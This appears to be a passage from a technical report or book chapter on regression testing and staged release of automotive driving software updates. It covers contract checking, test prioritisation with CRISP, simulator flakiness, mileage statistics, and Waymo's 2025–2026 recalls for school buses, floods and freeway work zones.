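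In *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (2022), Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues used contracts to check updates to an adaptive cruise control system with emergency braking. The system had 48 variants, which differed in radar, in software versions and in whether the car used speed-limit information. They divided the system into four levels, from the complete system down to individual software modules, and gave each component one or more contracts.

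After an update, they checked whether the changed module and its neighbours still satisfied the contract of the component one level up. If they did, that contract still held and the levels above needed no new check. Checking every contract in all 48 variants took 37 minutes. The three example updates needed much less:

| Update | Change to the contracts | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep acceleration commands within the permitted range | None | No check needed |
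| Limit cruise control to 120 km/h under an invented law | New limit for cruise control | 12.81 seconds |
| Stop frequent switching between throttle and brake | New behaviour for the switching module | 17.14 seconds |

These checks are fast enough for engineers to repeat after every change. But a contract check compares descriptions of modules, so it can miss a module whose code breaks its contract. The acceleration update fixed such a fault in the old cruise control, which issued commands outside the range its contract allowed, −3.5 to 2 metres per second squared.

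To catch such faults, Guissouma and colleagues used a monitor, a program that compares a module's inputs and outputs with its contract, and ran it in simulation. The car's speed looked almost the same before and after the correction, so an engineer who checked only the speed could have missed the fault. The monitor can also run in a customer's car and report any breach of the contract to the developer.

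The main drawback of contracts is the effort of writing them. Guissouma and colleagues covered only safety properties and warned that covering every requirement would take a great deal of effort, so engineers still need ordinary tests after each update. Contracts can also be too vague to catch a fault. The study's contract for the complete system required only that the car respond with throttle or brake, after some delay, when cruise control was on and radar data arrived. In the invented example, the car would satisfy that contract both before and after the faulty update.

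Contracts are one of several formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a model of the system. According to Ben Abdessalem and colleagues' 2018 review, most earlier formal methods for finding interactions covered only two functions at a time and left out sensors, actuators and the car's surroundings. The continuous motion of cars and pedestrians also makes many realistic models too difficult to check with formal methods.

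The number of configurations is less of an obstacle. Chechik describes "lifted" analysis, in which engineers label each part of a model with the features it belongs to and analyse all the configurations together. They can then see which configurations satisfy a requirement without proving each one separately. The analysis still depends on a model that includes the relevant connection.

### Real control units on a test bench

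Simulation on an ordinary computer can miss faults that depend on how fast a chip runs or how it wakes from sleep. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real control units to a simulator. The simulator supplies the sensor signals, the control units run their software and issue commands, and the simulated car responds.

Suppose the team tries to fix the invented braking update by starting to brake at 28 metres. In a simulation with brakes that respond instantly, the lowest time to collision is 1.73 seconds, and emergency braking stays off. On the bench, the brake controller takes 0.1 seconds to respond. The car travels another metre in that time, so it starts to slow at 27 metres, and the time to collision again falls to 1.41 seconds.

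Guissouma and colleagues built a bench of this kind. A main computer ran the driver-assistance software and sent commands over a vehicle network to two smaller boards, which acted as the brake and motor controllers. Another small computer passed the boards' outputs to a driving simulator on a PC, and the simulator returned sensor data to the main computer.

The bench could also receive updates remotely, so the researchers could test the installation as well as the driving. After an installation, the system had to reboot, which was the longest step, and then restart its software, which took about 3.6 seconds. A real car would have been unusable during both steps. Engineers could use a similar setup to interrupt an installation, combine old and new modules, or wake the control units from different power states. They could then look for resets and missing messages, which a model of the functions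 leaves out.

The bench in this study could not reveal steering problems because the simulator handled the steering. The bench also used development boards rather than parts from a production car. On any bench, engineers can find faults only in the hardware they have connected and the situations they have simulated.

Hardware tests are also slow because real control units have to run in real time, so a test of a 90-second coast takes at least 90 seconds. If each of the 14 pairwise tests took a minute, running them on 48 variants would take 11.2 hours, not counting the time to change the hardware. Makers also cannot keep every combination of sensors and control units in a laboratory, so Guissouma and colleagues recommended doing most of the checking in simulation. They still considered some tests on benches and in physical vehicles necessary before release.

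Engineers can check contracts after every change and run a search for interactions overnight. They can then use the bench for combinations that depend on timing, power states or particular hardware, and for any failure the search found. To test braking on a wet road, they need a real car on a test track, because a simulation is only as accurate as its models of tyre grip and brake wear.

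## Choosing which tests to run again

Any release may break something that worked in an earlier one, so engineers repeat old tests after a change, which is called regression testing. Each added test or configuration makes this take longer. Bombarda and colleagues built a suite of 224 simulated drives and reported that it takes 59 hours to run. However, they list 14.9 hours for the cruise control part and 9.5 for the lane keeping part, which together make only 24.4, and they do not explain the difference. Even at 24.4 hours, one computer would need almost three years to run the suite on all 1,024 software combinations that ten optional updates can produce.

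Cost is generally the greatest limit on testing in simulators, according to *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), a paper on a contest for self-driving test tools. Extra computers help with simulation but do little for tests that need a hardware bench or a track.

Engineers can run every test but start with the tests most likely to fail (prioritisation), or they can run only some of the tests (selection). Selection is riskier, because leaving out the wrong test can let a faulty release through, whereas running tests in a poor order only wastes time. Prioritisation saves no time on a sound release, because every test still has to run and pass.

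### Scoring a test by how nearly it failed

Bombarda and colleagues' framework, CRISP, does both. They reasoned that the new release is most likely to fail the tests that the old one barely passed.

The researchers simulated seven vehicles, from a 1,055 kg city car to a 2,062 kg pickup truck, in 22 scenarios. Twelve scenarios copied real roads, such as the A4 motorway near Bergamo. Adaptive cruise control had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping had to hold the vehicle within a metre of the centre of its lane. After leaving out scenarios that barely tested lane keeping, the researchers had 133 tests of cruise control and 91 of lane keeping. The original software passed them all.

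A test's score is the smallest margin by which the car met the requirement during the drive. If the car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and the gap narrows to 25 metres, the score is 5. A negative score means that the car broke the requirement. CRISP uses the scores from the old release to order the tests for the new one, lowest first.

To test CRISP, Bombarda and colleagues deliberately made five updates that degraded the driving. They compared CRISP with random order and with AP-DISC, a method that starts with tests in which the system's output signals change abruptly. AP-DISC had performed best in an earlier comparison, *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025).

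| Update | Failing tests | Detection score: CRISP / AP-DISC / random | Tests run to reach the first failure: CRISP / AP-DISC / random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control limited to 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 0.67 / 0.66 / 0.49 | 3 / 2 / 3.2 |
| Cruise control follows at 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 0.79 / 0.46 / 0.46 | 9 / 3 / 2.8 |
| Lane keeping limited to 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 0.68 / 0.66 / 0.46 | 1 / 1 / 4.8 |
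| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 0.63 / 0.70 / 0.53 | 1 / 1 / 2.6 |
| Lane keeping receives a tenth of the true curvature of the road ahead | 7 of 91 | 0.93 / 0.96 / 0.50 | 1 / 1 / 13.2 |
| Average | | 0.74 / 0.69 / 0.49 | 3.0 / 1.6 / 5.3 |

The detection score, known as the average percentage of faults detected, is higher when failing tests come earlier. For n tests, the usual formula is:

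score = 1 − (average position of the failing tests ÷ n) + 1/(2n)

If the first and fourth of ten tests fail, their average position is 2.5 and the score is 0.80. If the eighth and ninth fail, the score is 0.20. Even a perfect order scores less than 1, because the failing tests cannot all be in first position. With 46 failures in 133 tests, the highest possible score is 0.83, so CRISP's 0.67 on the first update is closer to a perfect order than it looks.

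CRISP's lead over AP-DISC comes entirely from the second update. Without it, AP-DISC would have averaged 0.74 and CRISP 0.73. CRISP's advantage also looks small by Bombarda and colleagues' measure of effect size. CRISP reached a failing test sooner in about 55% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

AP-DISC found the first failure only 1.4 tests sooner on average, or about nine minutes. The first failure is enough if engineers only need to know whether to reject a release, but diagnosing the fault requires the other failures too, so the detection score matters more for diagnosis. Random order's good result on the second update was partly luck, since random ordering would take 5.6 tests on average to reach the first of 23 failures in 133 tests.

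These updates were also unusually easy to catch, because four of the five made at least a sixth of the tests fail. If a subtler fault made only one of the 133 cruise-control tests fail, finding it by running the tests in random order would take 67 tests on average, or about 7.5 hours. A good order could save much more time in that case, but Bombarda and colleagues did not test such a fault.

In the second update, a car set to follow at 10 metres will break a 20-metre requirement by design. The study gives the limit as 20 metres in one place and 10 in another. If an update changes a requirement, engineers have to recalculate the old scores before using them to order the tests.

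A team without scores from an earlier release can order tests by the shape of the road. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one such method, which favours varied tests that should take little time to run, based on estimates from previous runs.

### Letting one vehicle stand for seven

CRISP can also leave tests out. For each scenario, it compares the highest and lowest of the seven vehicles' old scores. If they differ by no more than a threshold that the engineers set, only the lowest-scoring vehicle is tested again. Otherwise, all seven are. On the Pacific Coast Highway, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.94, so at a threshold of 5, only the pickup truck, which scored lowest, is tested again.

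For cruise control, a threshold of 5 saved time without missing any failures. At the loosest setting, CRISP missed 7 of the 46 failures under the first update and 1 of the 23 under the second, and saved about 4 of 15 hours.

The results for lane keeping varied much more. The loosest setting saved about 3 of 9.5 hours on each of the three updates, but it missed 6 of 33 failures on one and 17 of 25 (68%) on another. It missed none on the last update, where all seven failures came from one scenario and the chosen vehicle was one of those that failed.

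The update that lost 68% had shortened how far ahead lane keeping planned. An invented example shows how the rule can go wrong:

| Margin before leaving the permitted part of the lane | Old release | New release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pickup truck | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |
| Sports car | 0.50 m | −0.20 m |

The pickup and the sports car had similar scores on the old release, so only the pickup is tested on the new one. It passes, but the sports car would have failed. The vehicles handled the old software similarly, but the new software may affect them differently.

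Bombarda and colleagues also counted a failure in a skipped vehicle as found if the vehicle chosen to represent it failed. This is reasonable for deciding whether to reject a release, but engineers would still have to test the other six vehicles to find out which had the fault.

The reported saving of 3 hours is hard to reconcile with the rule for the loosest setting. According to the study, that setting ran exactly one vehicle per scenario, and all tests took about the same time. That would leave 13 of the 91 lane-keeping tests and save about 8 hours. Either the setting ran more tests than stated or the saving was larger than reported. Neither saving would justify missing 17 of 25 failures if the release was about to reach customers.

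Finally, Bombarda and colleagues tested the updates one at a time, so they tested none of the six possible pairings of the two cruise-control updates with the three lane-keeping updates. They also reported failures only for the function that each update changed. If one update weakens braking and another weakens steering, the car may enter a bend too fast for the steering to hold the lane, and neither update's results would show this. Tests for feature interactions therefore need to stay in the suite regardless of the selection rule.

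### Tests that change their verdict

Both ordering and selection assume that a test gives the same result every time. Often it doesn't, and engineers call such a test flaky.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a detailed open-source simulator. They changed nothing between runs, but the number of safety violations varied in 96 scenarios (43.6%). In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, it varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The driving software and scenarios also differed between the two simulators, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the simulators themselves.

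In some runs of one CARLA scenario, a neighbouring car accelerated ahead and cut in, causing a severe collision. In others, it stayed behind and hit the test car at a lower relative speed, and the test car carried on. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the recordings first diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the differences began with how the simulator sets up a scenario. These small differences then grew as the cars reacted to one another. Verdicts on collisions with other vehicles were among the least stable, while those on stop signs never varied.

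Estimates of how many simulation tests are flaky, meaning that their results can change between identical runs, vary widely. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found flaky results in as many as 74% of tests in some setups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and discarded them from its dataset. A carmaker should be more reluctant to discard flaky tests. If a tiny difference decides whether the car crashes, the car may be close to its limit in that scenario, and an update could easily make its performance there worse.

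Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, repeated one scenario 20 times with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car avoided a collision 16 times. If its true failure rate is one in five, engineers who run the test once would miss the failure 80% of the time, and they would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (0.8¹⁴ is 0.044). A team that reruns each failed test once and accepts a pass would record this failure 4% of the time, because both runs would have to fail.

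Comparing two releases takes even more runs. Suppose the old release fails 4 of 20 runs and the new one fails 8. If the two were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 15% of the time. The result justifies more runs but doesn't establish that the new release is worse.

Flakiness also affects CRISP's scores. Amini and colleagues showed that rerunning tests could change their scores and the number of failures found. If one vehicle's score varies by several metres between runs, a difference of 0.94 between seven vehicles is weak evidence of whether they behave alike. Engineers could run the old release several times and use the lowest score from each test, but 14 runs of the 224-test suite would take two weeks on one computer.

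Replaying recorded messages to a single module can give repeatable results faster than running full simulations. Huai and colleagues found that Apollo's planning module always gave the same output for the same input, and that results varied because messages reached it at different times. They recorded the messages during full simulations and replayed them to the planner alone. The replayed tests detected the same 658 collision failures every time and cut the time to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%. Engineers can test an updated planner this way until it chooses a different path from the old one. After that, the recording no longer matches what the car would have met, and they need a full simulation.

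In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) removed parts of a failing test until only the events needed for the failure remained. The shorter tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. The researchers tested the method on a lift-dispatching system and a small mobile robot, so it still needs a trial on road vehicles.

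### The gap between simulation and road

A simulator can produce the same wrong result every time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can mislead engineers. Tests create false confidence if the simulated world is easier than the real one, and engineers waste time on false alarms if the simulator produces failures that don't occur on the road.

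Fast simulators are the cheapest place to run a large test suite, so engineers choosing which tests to run again may be tempted to trust their results too much. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator. The two simulators gave the same verdict, mostly a pass, on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Both recorded a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

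Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the fast simulator only in those cases. In the same amount of time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. But when they took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed for emergency braking and 16% for the second driving system. The method is useful for finding faults, but those failure rates are too high for a pass in the fast simulator to count as evidence for release.

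Two detailed simulators can also disagree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes studies in which a failure found in one simulator did not recur in another. Agreement between independent simulators makes a test result more believable, but both could model tyres or pedestrians wrongly in the same way.

Engineers check a simulator against reality by comparing simulated drives with real ones. An update can make that evidence outdated by changing the part of the car whose behaviour they compared, or by taking the car into conditions that the comparison didn't cover. The Tesla Model 3's 2018 brake update is an example of the first. After the download, a simulator tuned to the old brakes would have been wrong about the car's stopping distance by 19 feet.

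Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test setup into six components, which help to identify the evidence an engineer needs to renew:

| Component | Update that makes the evidence stale | Comparison to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | The car may now drive in snow | Simulated and real snow-covered roads |
| Other road users | The car merges into smaller gaps | How real drivers react to those merges |
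| Perception | A retrained camera network | The new network's detections on matching real and simulated images |
| Localisation | A new method of finding the car's position | Position errors on real roads |
| Steering and braking | New brake software, or harder braking than before | Measured stops across the new range |
| Computer and control software | New software that takes longer to run | Delays on the real control unit |

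The perception row is the easiest to overlook. Simulated images may differ from real ones in texture or lighting without affecting the old network, but a retrained network may depend on those details. The simulated images are as realistic as before, but the evidence that the car responds to them as it would to real ones applies only to the old release.

Published research gives limited help in choosing which tests to run again. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues examined, only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and vehicle motion. They also warn that making one component more realistic does not prove that test verdicts have become more accurate.

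### When to run everything

Before a release, running all of Bombarda and colleagues' lane-keeping tests makes more sense than selecting some of them. The full set takes 9.5 hours, and splitting it between two computers would save more than the 3 hours they reported saving through selection. Selection is more useful for builds that engineers produce several times a day, and for tests on benches and tracks that are expensive to duplicate.

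A defensible rule is to run the whole suite, on every hardware variant due to receive the release, if any of these conditions holds:

- The release contains a retrained driving model, because engineers cannot trace which situations the retraining affects.
- The change-impact analysis cannot rule out an effect on steering, braking, driver monitoring or the timing of a component they share.
- The release combines changes that engineers have so far tested only separately.
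- A requirement or the simulator has changed, so the old scores no longer apply.
- A skipped test fails although the vehicle chosen to represent it passed.

Running only selected tests is therefore suitable only for changes that engineers can show to be contained, such as a new radio menu on a separate processor. Ordering the tests is worthwhile even for a full run, because it takes little effort once the scores exist and may expose a bad release within minutes. Each full run also supplies new scores for the next update. Flaky tests need repeated runs on both releases, starting with those that involve collisions or have the smallest margins.

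To apply the last condition, engineers have to run a random sample of the tests they meant to skip. For the update where test selection missed 17 failures, running ten of the skipped tests would have taken about an hour. If the loosest setting skipped 78 of the 91 tests, that sample would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the missed failures. If only one of the 78 tests would have failed, the chance drops to 13%, so a sample with no failures doesn't justify skipping a full run that another condition requires.

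## Releasing in stages and judging the new version on the road

Engineers who have finished testing a release still don't know how often it will fail in traffic. Serious failures are rare, so measuring their rate takes a great many miles of driving.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a release causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without causing one is e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one death in n miles would have been more than 95%.

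Kalra and Paddock applied this to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles on those roads, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the figure given in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

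Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their reliability. But by October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that rate, 275 million miles takes 2.6 years, but releases don't stay in service that long. If a release lasts ten weeks, the fleet drives 20 million miles with it. Even if no one dies in those miles, the upper bound on the release's fatality rate is 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

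The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). That assumption no longer holds once the system is updated or the vehicles start driving in a new city or through their first winter.

### Noticing that a release is worse

It is easier to find out whether a new release is worse than the old one. If a serious event happens once per million miles under the old release, engineers would expect 10 events over 10 million miles, or 20 if the update has doubled the rate. If they raise the alarm at the sixteenth event, a release with an unchanged rate would set it off by chance about 5% of the time, and they would miss a doubled rate 16% of the time.

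Engineers don't have to wait for the full 10 million miles if the new version performs badly. The sixteenth event comes after 8 million miles on average if the rate has doubled, and after 1.6 million if it has risen tenfold. Small regressions take far longer to detect. To detect a 20% increase with similar chances of error, engineers would need roughly 190 million miles, and more if they knew the old rate only from a short period of driving.

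The following table applies the same alarm to events of different frequency, for a fleet that drives two million miles a week.

| Event under the old release | Miles needed to detect a doubling | Time with the whole fleet | Time with 5% of the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once per 1,000 miles | 10,000 | 50 minutes | 17 hours |
| Once per 100,000 miles | 1 million | 3.5 days | 10 weeks |
| Once per million miles | 10 million | 5 weeks | 1.9 years |
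| Once per 100 million miles | 1 billion | 9.6 years | 192 years |

Engineers watch frequent events such as hard braking because they can gather data on them within hours, but they then have to show that hard braking is related to crashes. An update that made a car brake too gently would improve the hard-braking figures but could cause more crashes.

### How far the old release's mileage counts

If cars drive 20 million miles on each of ten successive releases, the developer has 200 million miles of experience, but only 20 million with any one release. Adding the figures together is only fair if none of the updates made the driving worse. Starting from zero with each release wastes evidence, since an update may leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged.

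Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao analysed this problem in a 2020 paper in the journal *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*. They combined evidence about the old system with an assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement, and looked for conclusions that would not be too optimistic. They found that using beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one can give too favourable an answer after some successful testing, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is more reliable. This is surprising because, given that certainty, the starting point looks cautious.

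In an invented example, an assessor considers three possible failure rates. She is certain that the update has fixed the worst faults, so software that would have failed ten times per million miles now fails only once.

| Serious failures per million miles | Belief about the old release | Belief about the new release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% |

The new release then drives a million miles without a serious failure. If the assessor starts from her beliefs about the old release, she ends up 92% confident that the rate is 0.1 per million miles, but only 71% confident if she starts from her actual beliefs about the new one. A million clean miles almost rules out a rate of 10, but a release with a rate of 1 would have a 37% chance of completing them without a serious failure. Her beliefs about the old release put four fifths of her doubt on a rate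 of 10, which the test could easily rule out. Starting from them would give her an estimated average failure rate of 0.17 per million miles instead of 0.36.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) continues this work by finding the worst case among many possible starting beliefs. This protects the assessor from accidentally choosing a convenient starting belief, but the result still depends on which beliefs she includes.

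Miles driven on the old release can still greatly reduce the driving needed to judge the new one. Suppose engineers have good evidence that the old release was safe, and they estimate a 5% chance that the update introduced a fault that occurs once per million miles. Three million miles without that fault would cut the estimate to about 0.3%, and a fleet of Waymo's size would drive them in a week and a half. If the suspected fault occurs only once per 10 million miles, the same reduction would take 30 million miles. Engineers can base the initial estimate for a contained code change on the change-impact analysis and on how often similar updates went wrong, but they have much less evidence for a retrained driving model.

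Mileage is also evidence mainly about the conditions in which the cars drove. When Waymo described its test methods in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), its taxi service in San Francisco and Phoenix did not yet use freeways. Those city miles were poor evidence of how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes, which later caused the company serious trouble.

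### Approving a release

No developer can drive 275 million miles before each update, so the decision to release has to rest on several kinds of evidence. One example is Waymo's collision avoidance testing, which examines how the system responds in urgent situations when another road user does something surprising. Waymo describes it as one of many complementary methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds a check after approval, in which staff monitor whether the cars meet the measures the approval relied on.

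In 2025 Waymo's safety staff published *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a set of guidelines for approving releases. The paper treats approval as a judgment about the risk that remains in a release, and it sets out criteria for the review and advice on who should make the decision. The staff wrote the criteria so that developers with other designs could use them too.

Using several criteria is better than using a single score because an average over all driving would hide some failures. For example, a release could reduce the predicted number of collisions and still drive past stopped school buses. But the criteria can only catch what the tests measure, and deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable" takes judgment. Waymo makes that judgment about its own product and does not publish the full results for each release, so outsiders mostly learn about a mistaken approval from what happens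 on the road.

Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 caused a harmful interaction between new prediction software and existing features that stopped its cars blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The older features had not caused this problem before the release.

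### Running the new version silently

Before a new version controls any cars, engineers can run it alongside the live one, a practice Tesla calls shadow mode. Both versions receive the same sensor data, but only the live version's commands reach the steering and brakes. The car records what the new version would have done, and engineers study the cases where the two versions differed.

Silent testing works well for finding false alarms. If new emergency-braking software would brake needlessly once per 50,000 miles, a million silent miles should reveal about 20 cases without the car ever braking needlessly. In a privately owned car, the software can also be compared with the driver. If the software would have braked hard, but the driver did nothing and nothing happened, the braking was probably unnecessary.

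Silent running could also have helped with the school buses. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to the fault. At two million miles a week, that is about one per 1.2 million miles. Four weeks of silent running on the whole fleet would have covered 8 million miles and produced six or seven cases in which the live version waited and the silent version would have gone. Someone would still have had to notice them among the harmless differences. If the versions differed once per 1,000 miles, there would have been 8,000 differences to sort through.

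The main weakness of silent running is that the car follows the live version when the two versions disagree. If the new version would have changed lanes but the live version does not, engineers never see how the driver behind would have reacted, or whether the new version would have handled the next ten seconds well. Replayed recordings in a laboratory have the same problem. Silent running also doesn't show how people respond to the new behaviour, and it needs a computer that can run two versions at once, which many cars lack. If both versions share a processor, the extra load may delay the live version and so introduce a fault.

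### From a few cars to the whole fleet

In a staged release, a small part of the fleet gets the update first. This limits how many cars a bad update can reach, and engineers learn something different about the update at each stage.

| Stage | What engineers can find | What they are likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | False alarms, crashes of the software, changed decisions | The consequences of those decisions |
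| Employees or safety drivers | Frequent faults, odd or uncomfortable driving | Rare faults, and how ordinary owners use the car |
| 1% of the fleet | Failed installations, resets, faults that most cars share | Faults in uncommon configurations or conditions |
| 10% to 50% | Moderate regressions, differences between cities | Rare injuries, problems of another season |
| Whole fleet | Events that happen once in millions of miles | Small changes in the rate of deaths |

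If a fleet drives two million miles a week, releasing an update to 1% of its vehicles gives 20,000 miles of driving in the first week. An event that happens once per 10,000 miles has an 86% chance of appearing in that time, but one that happens once per million miles has only a 2% chance. A first week without problems is therefore evidence only against frequent ones.

A careful staged release could easily have missed the school-bus fault. Waymo deployed the August release broadly in mid-September, and the first event that it later traced to the fault happened on 22 September. Waymo did not disclose how many cars had the release in the first weeks. If 5% of the fleet had it for four weeks, those cars would have driven 400,000 miles, and the chance of no citation at the later rate would have been about 70%.

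The choice of cars for the first stage matters as much as their number. It is better to draw them at random from every hardware group and every region, with extra cars from the small groups. Tesla owners who pick the "Advanced" update setting volunteer for earlier releases, and they may drive differently from other owners. Volvo's 2025 brake failure occurred only in cars with a particular brake module during a long coast downhill, so a first stage in a flat region could have run for months without revealing it.

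Engineers also need a comparison group that keeps the old release. If hard braking rises by 30% in a rainy week, they should check whether it rose as much in cars without the update. They can't make this comparison once the whole fleet has the new release.

During each stage, the team watches several signals:

- Module resets and late messages appear in the logs within hours. They would reveal a fault like Jeep's, but not a bad decision by software that is running normally.
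- Interventions by drivers show where people distrust the car. A fall in their number can mean better driving or less attentive drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) advises against basing safety claims on the trend in such takeovers.
- Requests for remote help play a similar part in driverless cars. They also fall if the software wrongly becomes more certain of itself.
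- Complaints and citations can reveal failures that the car recorded as normal driving. They arrive late, and their number depends on who is watching. Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing cars, and a city without such cameras might have reported nothing.

Waymo found its first school-bus event through its own monitoring, without a citation. Engineers identified the cause in October after analyzing the rising number of such events. The company's Field Safety Committee approved a repair on 30 October, 38 days after the first event, and the last car received it on 17 November.

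Waymo also released the repair in stages, over 12 days. Staging a repair is cautious, but each extra day leaves some cars with the known fault. The last citation that the company linked to the fault came on 14 November, before all the cars had received the repair.

### Going back to the old release

Rollback is the quickest remedy when an update has clearly made things worse and the old release was acceptable. Many computers in cars can keep two copies of their software, so the old one is still there if the new one fails to start. Rolling back a whole car is harder because the old software has to work with the current maps, with any stored data that the update converted, and with other modules that have changed in the meantime. A developer therefore needs to test the rollback before release, including on cars that skipped an update.

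Reverting to an earlier release also brings back whatever problems the update had fixed, which was the difficulty with Volvo's brakes and camera. For some faults, there is no good earlier release. Waymo's 2026 recalls for flooded roads and freeway work zones both covered software dating back to March 2022, and the system had apparently never learned to handle those conditions well.

The school-bus fault would have been a better candidate for rollback, since it appeared only with the August release. Waymo instead wrote a hotfix, a small repair outside the normal release schedule, and did not explain this choice in its recall report. The August release may have contained improvements Waymo did not want to lose, and by Waymo's count the fault had caused no collisions. But Waymo knew the cause in October, and returning to the earlier behaviour might have prevented some of the later violations.

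### Restricting first and repairing later

If neither release is safe in some situation, the operator can keep the cars away from it. For example, on 20 April 2026 Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. One of its cars, with nobody inside, had come to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and driven in. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the change. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

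Such a limit works only if the operator knows when the dangerous conditions are present. On 20 May a storm flooded Atlanta, and one of Waymo's cars got stuck. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's internal triggers took effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

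The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) includes an account from Rachael Knudsen, a videographer who was a passenger in another car that afternoon. The car got stuck three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed, and remote staff had to reverse it out of the water twice. A 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict, but the company did not answer.

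Waymo then suspended service in six cities, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported. In November it stopped its Bay Area service during another storm, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Stopping the whole service is a crude limit, but it does not require predicting which streets will flood.

The problems in freeway work zones took longer to deal with and had a worse outcome. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles, gives the dates up to June. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* give those from November.

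| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 April | A Waymo drives past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it learns of closures and responds to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
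| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until engineers find and address the causes |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 29 June | All driverless vehicles have the new software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed work zone on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
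| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles bans Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |

Waymo lifted the April restriction after taking measures aimed at closures like those in Phoenix, but in May the cars failed in a different way, by driving between cones. The broader June software improved the recognition of work zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. The 17 June version of the report gave NHTSA only a general description of these improvements because Waymo had not yet finished deploying them.

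The cars had been back on freeways for 19 weeks when three entered the work zone near Burlingame. The department noted that this happened after the corrective actions, and called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard". It wants evidence that the cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states.

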